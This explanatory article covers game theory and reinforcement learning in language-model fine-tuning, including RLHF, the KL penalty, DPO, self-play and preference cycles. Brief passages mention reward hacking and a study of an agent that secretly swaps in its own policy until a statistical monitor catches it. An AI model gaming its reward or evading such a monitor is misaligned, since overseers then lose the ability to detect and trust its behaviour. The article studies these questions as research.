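# Game theory and reinforcement learning in the fine-tuning of language models

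## What do reinforcement learning and game theory each say about fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning is the stage of training in which developers adjust a language model that can already continue text so that it gives better answers. Most descriptions of it come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for each and shifts toward the actions that earn more. The same training can also be described using game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on what other parties decide. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys dozens of methods that draw on game theory. The two vocabularies overlap a good deal, since a "policy" in reinforcement learning is close to a "strategy" in game theory, and "reward" is close to "payoff". The two descriptions differ on whether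 the thing that judges or opposes the model stays fixed while the model learns.

### The model as a policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, picks an action and receives a reward. The first example in Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. A policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. The thermostat starts with a random policy and, over many rounds of trial and error, learns to heat the room when it is cold.

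For a language model, the prompt is the state and the model is the policy. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Large Language Models as Agents in Two-Player Games* (Liu, Sun and Li, 2024) treats each token as a separate action. Researchers more often simplify the problem by treating the complete response as a single action. This makes it a contextual bandit, in which the model receives a prompt, produces one response and gets one reward, which ends the round.

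Much of the usual reinforcement learning machinery is unnecessary for fine-tuning. The thermostat's action changes the next temperature it faces, but a response normally has no influence on the next prompt, which comes from a dataset. So there is no chain of future states to plan for and no need to discount later rewards. Lambert adds that the policy starts from a pretrained model that is already good at many things, rather than from random behaviour as in most textbook problems. This matters for the objective below.

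The simplification makes the set of possible actions very large. *REBEL* (2024), which presents a training algorithm built on the bandit view, notes that the number of actions grows exponentially with the length of the response. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are more than 10^510 possible sequences of a hundred tokens. Nobody can score them all, so every practical method works from samples.

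### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from comparisons. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, a learned function that gives a single response a single score, written $r(x, y)$ for prompt $x$ and response $y$. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

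$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers the first response. It is 0.50 when the two scores are equal, 0.73 when the first response scores one point higher, and 0.88 when it scores two points higher. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) traces the formula to the theory of discrete choice, which economists and psychologists developed to explain why the same person chooses differently on different occasions. Suppose an annotator perceives each response's true score plus a random error and picks the response with the larger sum. If the errors are independent and have the standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula.

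To fit the scores, developers minimize a loss for each comparison in the data:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

The loss is large when the reward model scores the rejected response above the chosen one, and it shrinks toward zero as the chosen response's score rises further above the rejected one's. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. Lambert reports that OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to fit the reward model for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and another 31,000 to train the policy against that reward model.

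Giving each response a single score is a strong assumption because it puts all the responses in one order. If A outscores B and B outscores C, then A outscores C, and A's lead over C is the sum of the other two leads. A Bradley-Terry model that predicts a 0.73 probability that annotators prefer A to B, and the same for B over C, must therefore predict 0.88 for A over C, even if annotators who compare A and C directly choose A at a different rate.

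Some tasks need no annotators because a program can check the answer using a unit test, a known solution or the rules of a game. The result of this check serves as a verifiable reward. In one reproduction of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, reported by Zeng and colleagues, a response gets +1 for the correct format and −1 for an incorrect one. It gets another +2 if the answer fully matches the known solution, −1.5 if it doesn't match, and −2 if the answer is missing or unreadable. Such rewards reflect only the qualities that the program checks. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which learned from rule-based rewards alone, tended to mix languages in its responses, so DeepSeek added further training stages to improve the prose.

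### The KL-penalized objective

With a reward in hand, the obvious course would be to make the expected reward as large as possible. In practice developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which is the model as it stood before this step of fine-tuning:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

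Here $\pi$ is the new policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference. The second term contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new one favours responses that are rare under the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily that divergence is penalised. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, the statistical reason for the penalty is that it keeps the policy near the region where the reward model had training data and the language is known to be reasonable. Outside that region the reward model's scores are guesswork, and a policy trained to maximise them may learn reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

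Training on human preferences and training on verifiable rewards share this objective. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), they differ only in where $r$ comes from.

The objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalizing model output, sets it out in full. Fix a prompt and treat the probability of each response as a separate unknown, with the constraint that all of them sum to 1. Attach a multiplier $\lambda$ to the constraint, differentiate with respect to $\pi(y\mid x)$ and set the result to zero:

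$$r(x,y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for the policy gives $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ times a factor that is the same for every response. The constraint fixes that factor, which leaves

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

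The objective is strictly concave for any positive beta, so it has only one best policy, which is proportional to the reference policy times exp(reward / beta).

For example, if the reference gives a curt answer with probability 0.8 and a full answer with probability 0.2, and their rewards are 0 and 1 respectively, then the full answer's probability under the policy is 0.22 at beta = 10, 0.40 at beta = 1, 0.65 at beta = 0.5, and above 0.999 at beta = 0.1. As beta goes to zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses among those the reference can produce. A response with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability at any beta, however high its reward.

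*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* treats the formula as a generalized form of Bayesian updating. The reference policy serves as the prior, exp(reward / beta) as the evidence, and the fine-tuned policy as the posterior. This interpretation helps show why fine-tuning reweights outputs the model could already produce.

Having a formula is not the same as having the policy, since $Z(x)$ runs over every possible response. Algorithms such as REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO therefore approach the solution by sampling. In its simplest form the procedure draws several responses to a prompt, scores them, and nudges the model's parameters so that responses with above-average scores become more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes another route. The formula implies that

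$$r(x,y) - r(x,y') = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)}$$

with $Z(x)$ cancelling out. DPO puts the right-hand side into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model. The two routes do not always end in the same place. Zeng and colleagues relay a toy case in which the data compare only two responses and the reference never gives a third. A policy can minimize the DPO loss there while moving some of its probability to that third response, which the exact solution above rules out.

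### Players, strategies and payoffs

Everything so far has involved only one learner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* shows what changes when there is a second agent, starting with a traveller who must cross a river by one of three bridges. One is safe, one carries a 10% risk of falling rocks and one a 20% risk of a cobra bite. The traveller compares the risks and takes the safe bridge. In the second version, the traveller is a fugitive, and an armed pursuer on the far bank can wait at only one bridge. Unlike the rocks and cobras, the pursuer responds to the fugitive's plans, so any argument for taking the safe bridge is also an argument for the pursuer to wait there. The same is true of any other bridge the fugitive might choose by reasoning that the pursuer can repeat.

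A game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and the payoff each receives for every combination of strategies. In a zero-sum game, such as chess or tic-tac-toe, one player's gain is always the other's loss. A general-sum game allows outcomes that are better or worse for both. A best response is the strategy that does best against a given strategy of the other player. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing only their own.

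Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example of a game in which no single move can be part of an equilibrium. The table gives the row player's payoff, and the other player receives the negative of that number.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

In rock-paper-scissors, whatever pair of moves the players choose, at least one of them would have done better with a different move. A stable outcome therefore requires mixed strategies, which assign a probability to each move and leave the choice to chance. Suppose an opponent plays rock 40% of the time and the other two moves 30% each. Paper then earns 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 per round on average, rock earns 0 and scissors loses 0.1, so the best response is to play paper every time. The opponent's best response to that is to play scissors every time, and so on. This cycle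 stops only when both players give each move a probability of one third. Every move then earns zero on average, so neither player can gain by switching.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this way out exists for every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves. Write $u(p,q)$ for the row player's expected payoff when the row player uses mixed strategy $p$ and the column player uses $q$. His minimax theorem states that

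$$\max_{p}\min_{q} u(p,q) = \min_{q}\max_{p} u(p,q)$$

On the left side, the row player reveals a strategy first and the column player chooses the most damaging reply. On the right side, the order is reversed. The order matters in rock-paper-scissors if players must commit to a single move, because a player who announces "rock" loses. It makes no difference if they can use mixed strategies, because an opponent cannot exploit the announcement "one third each". The value of the game is the number that both sides equal, which is zero in rock-paper-scissors.

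John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies, but a general-sum game may have several, and they need not be equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which both players get 10 if they coordinate on one option, 1 if they coordinate on another, and nothing if they fail to match. Coordinating on the second option is still an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0.

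In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy before the other, the follower, chooses. The follower plays a best response to the leader's strategy. The leader foresees this and chooses $\pi_1$ to maximize $J_1(\pi_1, \pi_2^*(\pi_1))$, where $J_1$ is the leader's payoff and $\pi_2^*(\pi_1)$ is the follower's best response to $\pi_1$. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cortez burned his ships on the Mexican coast in full view of the Aztecs, so his soldiers could not retreat and had to fight. The Aztecs withdrew because they could see this commitment before choosing what to do.

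### When one learner becomes two

A language model's policy is literally a mixed strategy, because it gives each response a probability. Training the model becomes a game when what counts as good for it depends on another party that also adapts. Liu and colleagues show that if the other player's policy stays fixed, that policy becomes part of the environment, and the learner faces an ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning problem. The optimal policy in that problem is what game theorists call a best response. When both players are learning, neither has a fixed target to optimize against, and the natural thing to look for is an equilibrium.

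Cai and colleagues discuss IPO, a method on the border between reinforcement learning and game theory. IPO trains a policy to produce responses that annotators prefer to those of a comparison policy. Although the objective is a probability of winning, the comparison policy is chosen in advance and never changes, so IPO solves a one-player problem. The resulting policy has no guarantee against a stronger opponent. If the comparison policy also learns, with the opposite aim, the same payoff defines a two-player game.

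The second player may be another policy that answers the same prompt and is rewarded when annotators prefer its answer. It may be the reward model, if developers keep retraining it on the policy's latest output. It may also be a task setter, such as an attacker model that learns to write prompts on which the first model fails. Or it may be the human giving feedback, since people who know that their feedback shapes a model can misreport their preferences to move it toward what they want.

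In game theory, a player can be anything that behaves, at least roughly, as if it were maximizing a quantity, so calling a reward model a player does not imply that it has wishes. A training procedure that keeps adjusting a network's parameters to increase some objective meets this standard, but a frozen network does not. Human annotators are a more doubtful case because, although they have aims of their own, whether they pursue them strategically when they label data is an empirical question.

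### Three answers and three groups of annotators

The rest of the discussion uses one small example. A prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the annotators fall into three groups, each with a consistent ranking of the answers.

| Share of annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | A | B | C |
| 40% | B | C | A |
| 25% | C | A | B |

Suppose a randomly chosen annotator compares two of the answers. The first and third groups prefer A to B, so A beats B with probability 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60. The first and second groups prefer B to C, so B beats C with probability 0.75. The second and third groups prefer C to A, so C beats A with probability 0.65. Each entry in the next table is the probability that the annotator prefers the row's answer to the column's. Identical answers count as a tie.

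| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a pattern that voting theorists call a Condorcet cycle. Each annotator's preferences are consistent, and the cycle appears only when the groups are pooled. Zeng and colleagues give a symmetrical example with three people whose rankings are each consistent but whose average preferences form a cycle, with each option preferred to the next with probability 2/3. A Bradley-Terry reward model cannot reproduce such a cycle, because A's score would have to exceed B's, B's exceed C's and C's exceed A's.

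The table can also be read as the payoffs of a game in which two players each submit an answer, and each receives the probability that the annotator prefers theirs. The two payoffs always add up to 1, so subtracting one half from each makes the game zero-sum. It has the same circular structure as rock-paper-scissors, but with unequal margins. Although B is the first choice of the largest group, 60% of annotators prefer A to B. C beats A with 65%, and B beats C with 75%.

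## Is ordinary training from human feedback already a game?

Standard RLHF trains one network at a time. Developers fit the reward model, freeze it and then train the policy against it, so neither network faces an opponent that adapts. The equations still contain a game in two places. The KL penalty equals the harm that a hypothetical opponent could do by tampering with the rewards. Fitting a reward to examples of good answers is equivalent to a contest between a reward and a policy, and the reward in that contest can be a real network.

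### The KL penalty as an opponent

Suppose an opponent can subtract an amount $D(y)$ from the reward of each response $y$. A negative $D(y)$ adds to the reward. For a fixed prompt, the KL penalty can be written as

$$\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \max_{D}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[D(y)] - \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{D(y)/\beta}\big]\Big\}$$

The first term in the braces is the reward the policy loses on average, and the second is a penalty on the opponent for tampering.

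To see why the equation holds, take any $D$ and let $q_D$ be the reference policy reweighted by $e^{D/\beta}$, so that $q_D(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{D(y)/\beta} / \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^{D/\beta}]$. Solving this for $D$ and substituting it into the braces gives

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{q_D(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right] = \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|q_D)$$

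The last divergence is never negative, so the opponent can't do more harm than the KL penalty. It does exactly that much when $q_D$ equals $\pi$, which happens when $D(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$. The opponent therefore takes reward from responses that the policy favours more than the reference does, and adds reward to those it has neglected. Putting this into the RLHF objective turns it into a game:

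$$\max_{\pi}\min_{D}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r(y) - D(y)\big] + \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{D(y)/\beta}\big]$$

*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) derives a close variant of this game for a wider family of penalties and for tasks with many steps. It also shows that penalizing the opponent for reducing rewards is equivalent to limiting how much it can reduce them. For the KL penalty, the opponent may choose any $D$ for which the average of $e^{D/\beta}$ under the reference is at most 1. It can therefore lower the reward of a response with reference probability $p$ by at most $\beta\log(1/p)$. At $\beta = 0.1$, this limit is 0.07 for a response that the reference gives half the time and 1.38 for one that it gives once in a million. A reward model's scores are also least reliable on such rare responses.

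At the optimum, every response has the same reward after the opponent's subtraction. The best policy is $\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, so the opponent subtracts $D(y) = r(y) - \beta\log Z$, which leaves $\beta\log Z$ for every response. If one response had more reward left than the others, the policy would gain by giving it more often, and the opponent would then subtract more from it. Similarly, at the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, all three moves have the same expected payoff.

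This guarantees that if the true reward is $r - D$ for some $D$ within the budget, the policy's average true reward is at least $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the quantity that RLHF maximizes. A heavier penalty protects the policy against larger tampering but lowers the value of the objective. Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate this trade-off in a small grid world, where an agent earns 5 points for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. The guarantee covers only errors within the budget, and nothing in the derivation connects the budget to the errors of a particular reward model, which could easily be larger.

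### What RLHF does with the three answers

In the three-answer example, the developers would start by fitting a reward to comparisons. If they collect equally many comparisons of each pair of answers and set C's score to 0, the Bradley-Terry fit gives A a score of about 0.07 and B about 0.34. B scores highest because its winning probabilities against the other two answers add up to 1.15, compared with 0.95 for A and 0.90 for C.

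The fitted scores predict that 43% of annotators prefer A to B, when 60% do. They also predict 58% for B over C instead of 75%, and 48% for C over A instead of 65%. Each prediction is about 17 percentage points too low because a single score per answer cannot represent the cycle.

The table shows the policy that results when the reference policy gives each answer a third of the time and beta is 0.1, along with the opponent's best choice against it.

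| | Fitted reward | Policy's probability | Amount the opponent subtracts | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.07 | 6% | −0.17 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.34 | 91% | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.00 | 3% | −0.24 | 0.24 |

A policy that always gave B would have a higher average fitted reward, 0.34 rather than 0.31. But the opponent could then raise the rewards of A and C as much as it liked without helping the policy, which would never give those answers. The opponent could therefore use its whole budget to lower B's reward by 0.110, leaving 0.226, compared with the 0.236 that the mixed policy secures. Hedging gains little here, but it explains why the policy keeps some probability on answers that the reward model ranks lower.

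### The same objective as Bayesian inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain the penalty without any opponent. Without the penalty, a policy that only maximizes reward would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They call this distribution collapse and consider it a flaw in the objective itself, separate from reward hacking, because a language model should be able to give varied answers and express uncertainty.

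With the penalty, the objective can be rearranged as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*)$$

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof of the equivalence. Since the posterior's normalizing constant $Z$ does not depend on the policy $\pi$, training amounts to moving $\pi$ as close as possible to the target $\pi^*$, the Bayesian posterior. The same constant appears in the game, where every response is worth $\beta\log Z$ at equilibrium.

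The Bayesian account separates the choice of target from the method of reaching it. One method is fine-tuning, and another is to filter the model's samples as it generates them, without changing the model. Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning. They point out that maximizing reward without the penalty degrades the text, and that other methods that minimize a divergence from a target work well without being reinforcement learning.

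The two accounts give the same policy for every reward and every beta, so no experiment on the trained policy can distinguish them. But the Bayesian account explains why the policy should remain a varied distribution even if the reward is right, while the game account explains what the policy gains if the reward is wrong and how wrong the reward can be before the guarantee fails.

In practice, the explicit penalty may matter less than either account suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that using it often gives much the same result as stopping training once the divergence reaches a threshold. It also cites a finding that, for the same divergence, the penalty raises the reward model's score but not the true reward. Neither account specifies what beta should be, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that theirs offers little guidance on such settings.

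### Setting beta with a different game

*Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (Harris, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a game that determines beta. An agent secretly replaces the reference policy with its own and collects reward for each response. A monitor reads the responses one by one and stops the agent once a statistical test indicates that the responses don't come from the reference. The test's false-alarm probability is at most $\alpha$.

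The monitor's best test compares how likely the responses are under the two policies. For small $\alpha$, it takes about $\log(1/\alpha)/D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ responses on average to catch the agent. The agent's expected total is this number multiplied by its average reward per response, so its best policy maximizes

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)]}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

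If $\beta^*$ is the largest achievable ratio, then $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta^* D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is zero for the best policy and no higher for any other. The best policy therefore maximizes the ordinary RLHF objective with $\beta = \beta^*$. To find $\beta^*$, Harris and colleagues train a policy at a trial $\beta$ and check the sign of the objective. If it is positive, $\beta$ is too low, and if it is negative, $\beta$ is too high. They then halve the remaining interval and train again.

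The method requires the reference policy to have a negative average reward, since otherwise the agent could deploy the reference and collect reward forever. The zero point of the reward therefore matters, although it does not in ordinary RLHF. In their experiments, Harris and colleagues subtract the reference's average reward and a further margin from the reward. In their theory, this margin can represent the smallest improvement that would justify training.

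In the three-answer example, the policy depends heavily on this margin. With a margin of 0.10, $\beta^*$ is about 0.10 and the policy gives B 90% of the time. With a margin of 0.05, $\beta^*$ is about 0.22 and the policy gives B 66% of the time. Above a margin of about 0.20, no policy earns a positive reward and the game has no useful solution. Developers therefore still have to choose the margin, though a minimum worthwhile improvement may be easier to think about than a penalty coefficient.

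The experiments used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B with a single prompt, "Once upon a time", and rewarded longer responses. GPT-5-mini judged whether the stories remained coherent. The method produced policies near the bend in the curve of length against coherence, where making stories longer starts to reduce coherence sharply. Training with a grid of beta values, using the same number of runs, also traced out this curve, but someone would still have had to pick a point on it.

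Harris and colleagues also tested how quickly a monitor could detect a hypothetical provider that charges by the token and secretly trains its model to write longer responses. With Llama and a margin of 0.1, a monitor that had trained its own estimate of the provider's policy needed 5.3 responses on average to detect the change. A test that averaged over a grid of policies needed 9.5 and had a false alarm rate of 15%, compared with 1% for the trained monitor. These are early results on an artificial task, and the theory holds in the limit of very rare false alarms, whereas the tests allowed a rate of 5%.

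### Learning a reward as a contest

Inverse reinforcement learning is used to find a reward that would explain examples of good behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning starts with a reward and is used to find a policy. The standard approach, as Zeng and colleagues describe it, is to assume that the people who wrote the examples follow the KL-penalized policy for some unknown reward, and choose the reward that makes their examples most likely.

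Under that assumption, the average log-likelihood of the examples, multiplied by beta, is $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{data}}[r] - \beta\log Z$ plus a constant. The term $\beta\log Z$ is the highest value that any policy can reach on the RLHF objective with reward $r$. Choosing the most likely reward is therefore the same as solving

$$\max_{r}\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{data}}[r(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] + \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

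The reward player tries to score the human examples higher than the policy's responses. The policy player tries to close this gap in scores while staying near the reference. If the reward player can choose any function, it can keep finding a gap until the policy's responses have the same distribution as the examples.

RLHF from comparisons is a shortened version of this contest. Developers train the reward model once, on a fixed set of comparisons, and then train the policy to score well on it. Developers who retrain the reward model on the policy's new responses add further rounds.

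Self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, plays the contest over several rounds with only one network. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, begin with a model that has already learned to imitate a set of example responses. In each round, the current model $\pi_t$ answers the same prompts. A reward player $f$ then learns to score the examples above these answers, and a policy player maximizes $f$ with a KL penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, for moving away from $\pi_t$. The policy player's best response is proportional to $\pi_t e^{f/\lambda}$, so each new policy corresponds to a reward of the form

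$$f(y) = \lambda\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)}$$

up to a constant. Chen and colleagues substitute this into the reward player's loss, so that training the reward player directly produces the next policy. That policy then supplies the answers for the next round.

In the ideal case, the next policy is proportional to $\pi_t\,(p_{\mathrm{data}}/\pi_t)^{1/\lambda}$, where $p_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the distribution of the examples. Suppose 80% of the examples answer a question fully and 20% answer it curtly, while the model answers fully 20% of the time and curtly 80%. With $\lambda = 2$, the model's share of full answers rises to 50% after one round and 67% after two. The process stops when the model matches the examples, so the model cannot do better than they do.

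In the 2024 experiments, SPIN raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16, with smaller gains in each successive round. More epochs of ordinary imitation added less than 1%. The target responses, though described in the paper as human, came from OpenAI's models, so the model was learning to match a stronger model's output.

It is also unclear how much the game contributed. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that a version of SPIN with a linear loss and fresh samples from the current policy has the same average update as ordinary imitation, so the model's own samples contribute nothing on average. The proof doesn't cover the experiments by Chen and colleagues, who use a logistic loss, partly because a linear one can grow without limit.

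### If DPO is equivalent, why keep a reward model?

*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO, 2023) removes the separate reward player from RLHF by writing the reward in terms of the policy. Choosing a policy then also means choosing a reward to which that policy is the best response.

Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO and two-stage RLHF reach the same policy if the reward models and policies can represent the same set of rewards, the optimization is exact, and the network can represent the best policy. Yet two-stage training does better in many published studies. This is puzzling because a reward model trained on a set of comparisons cannot contain more information about human preferences than the comparisons do, and sampling from the policy adds none.

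Swamy and colleagues reproduced this gap in a controlled experiment. They trained Pythia models to summarize text using two methods, with the same starting model, human comparisons and DPO loss. The first method applied the loss directly to the human comparisons. In the second, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. The second method had a higher win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, even when it started from the policy the first method had produced and used no new human data.

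They then tested several explanations. Adding enough prompts to nearly triple the data barely changed the result, though it should have helped if extra samples simply made optimization easier. The advantage remained when all the comparisons came from one policy, though it should have disappeared if it came from reward models being better at using varied data. Both conditions used the same KL penalty, so different treatment of the penalty couldn't be the whole explanation. Reward models generalized better to new responses than the rewards implied by DPO policies, but they were also more accurate on familiar data, which still needed explaining.

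The remaining explanation is that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with a maze. Recognizing a good route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas a policy must specify which way to turn in every cell. Similarly, a language model has to choose each token in light of everything that could follow, while a reward model only scores the finished response. The reward implied by DPO is built from those token choices, so learning it is as hard as learning the policy. Two-stage training first finds a simple reward that fits the comparisons, then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards. In the game, a separate reward player helps because it tends to choose simple rewards.

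If this explanation is right, the gap should vanish when judging is no easier than writing. With two-word summaries, the reward model's advantage shrank to about 1 percentage point at most. It disappeared when the reward measured word overlap with a reference summary, which a judge can't compute without knowing the reference text. The two-word result is weaker evidence because such short summaries may also leave less room for improvement. All the experiments tested fairly small models on summarization, and Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others.

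In the three-answer example, training a separate reward model first has no advantage over DPO. Any set of scores corresponds to a policy and the comparisons cover every pair, so exact DPO also gives B 91% of the time. Both methods rely on Bradley-Terry scores, and both favor B even though 60% of annotators prefer A to B.

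## What if no reward function fits the preferences?

In the three-answer example, more data would not help the reward model, because no set of scores can reproduce the cycle in the pooled votes.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) gives a way to measure the part of the preferences that scores can't represent. Under two assumptions, any preference function is the sum of a transitive part, which scores can represent, and a cyclic part, which averages to zero for each response. In the example, the majorities preferring A to B, B to C and C to A exceed one half by 10, 25 and 15 percentage points. The cyclic part is the average of these, about 16.7 points, which is roughly how far the fitted reward underestimates each majority. Subtracting it leaves −6.7, 8.3 and −1.7, so the reward model reverses two of the three majorities.

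### When does a reward function exist?

A reward function agrees with the majority on a pair of responses if it gives the higher score to the one the majority prefers. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that, if no pair is exactly tied, a reward function can agree with the majority on every pair if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle.

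If the preferences contain no cycle, some reward function fits them. Some response must beat all the others, because otherwise one could keep moving from each response to one that beats it and eventually return to an earlier response, completing a cycle. That response gets the highest score, and repeating the process on the remaining responses scores them all. Checking for cycles of three is enough, because any longer cycle implies one. If a longer cycle begins with $y_1$ beating $y_2$ and $y_2$ beating $y_3$, then either $y_3$ beats $y_1$, which makes a cycle of three, or $y_1$ beats $y_3$, and dropping $y_2$ leaves a shorter cycle to which the same argument applies.

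A Bradley-Terry model is harder to fit, because it must match the size of each majority as well as its direction. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives the exact condition. The log-odds of the comparisons, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, must add up to zero around every loop of responses. In the three-answer example, they add up to 0.405 + 1.099 + 0.619 = 2.123, so no Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences exactly.

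A Bradley-Terry reward can be highest for the wrong response even when there is no majority cycle. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two annotators rank three responses $y_1, y_2, y_3$, and three annotators rank them $y_3, y_1, y_2$. Since 60% prefer $y_3$ to each alternative, it is the Condorcet winner. But $y_1$ wins 100% of its comparisons with $y_2$ and 40% of those with $y_3$, so its average is 70%, compared with 60% for $y_3$. If each pair is compared equally often, the fitted reward is highest for $y_1$. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) connects this failure to the Borda count, a voting rule that adds up each candidate's wins over all the others.

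### How likely is a cycle?

Liu and colleagues also prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. Their proof uses the Luce model, in which each response $y_i$ has a positive weight $\lambda_i$. An annotator picks a favourite with probability proportional to its weight, picks second place from the remaining responses in the same way, and continues until the ranking is complete. With $n$ responses, a fixed panel of at least three annotators and weights that stay between fixed limits,

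$$P(\text{cycle}) \geq 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants that do not depend on $n$.

Suppose, as a simple case, that three annotators each rank the responses at random. For any three responses, the majority preferences form a cycle in 12 of the 216 combinations of rankings, or 1 in 18. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate trios, which form cycles independently of one another, so the probability of a cycle is at least $1 - (17/18)^{10}$, or about 44%. With 300 responses, it is above 99%.

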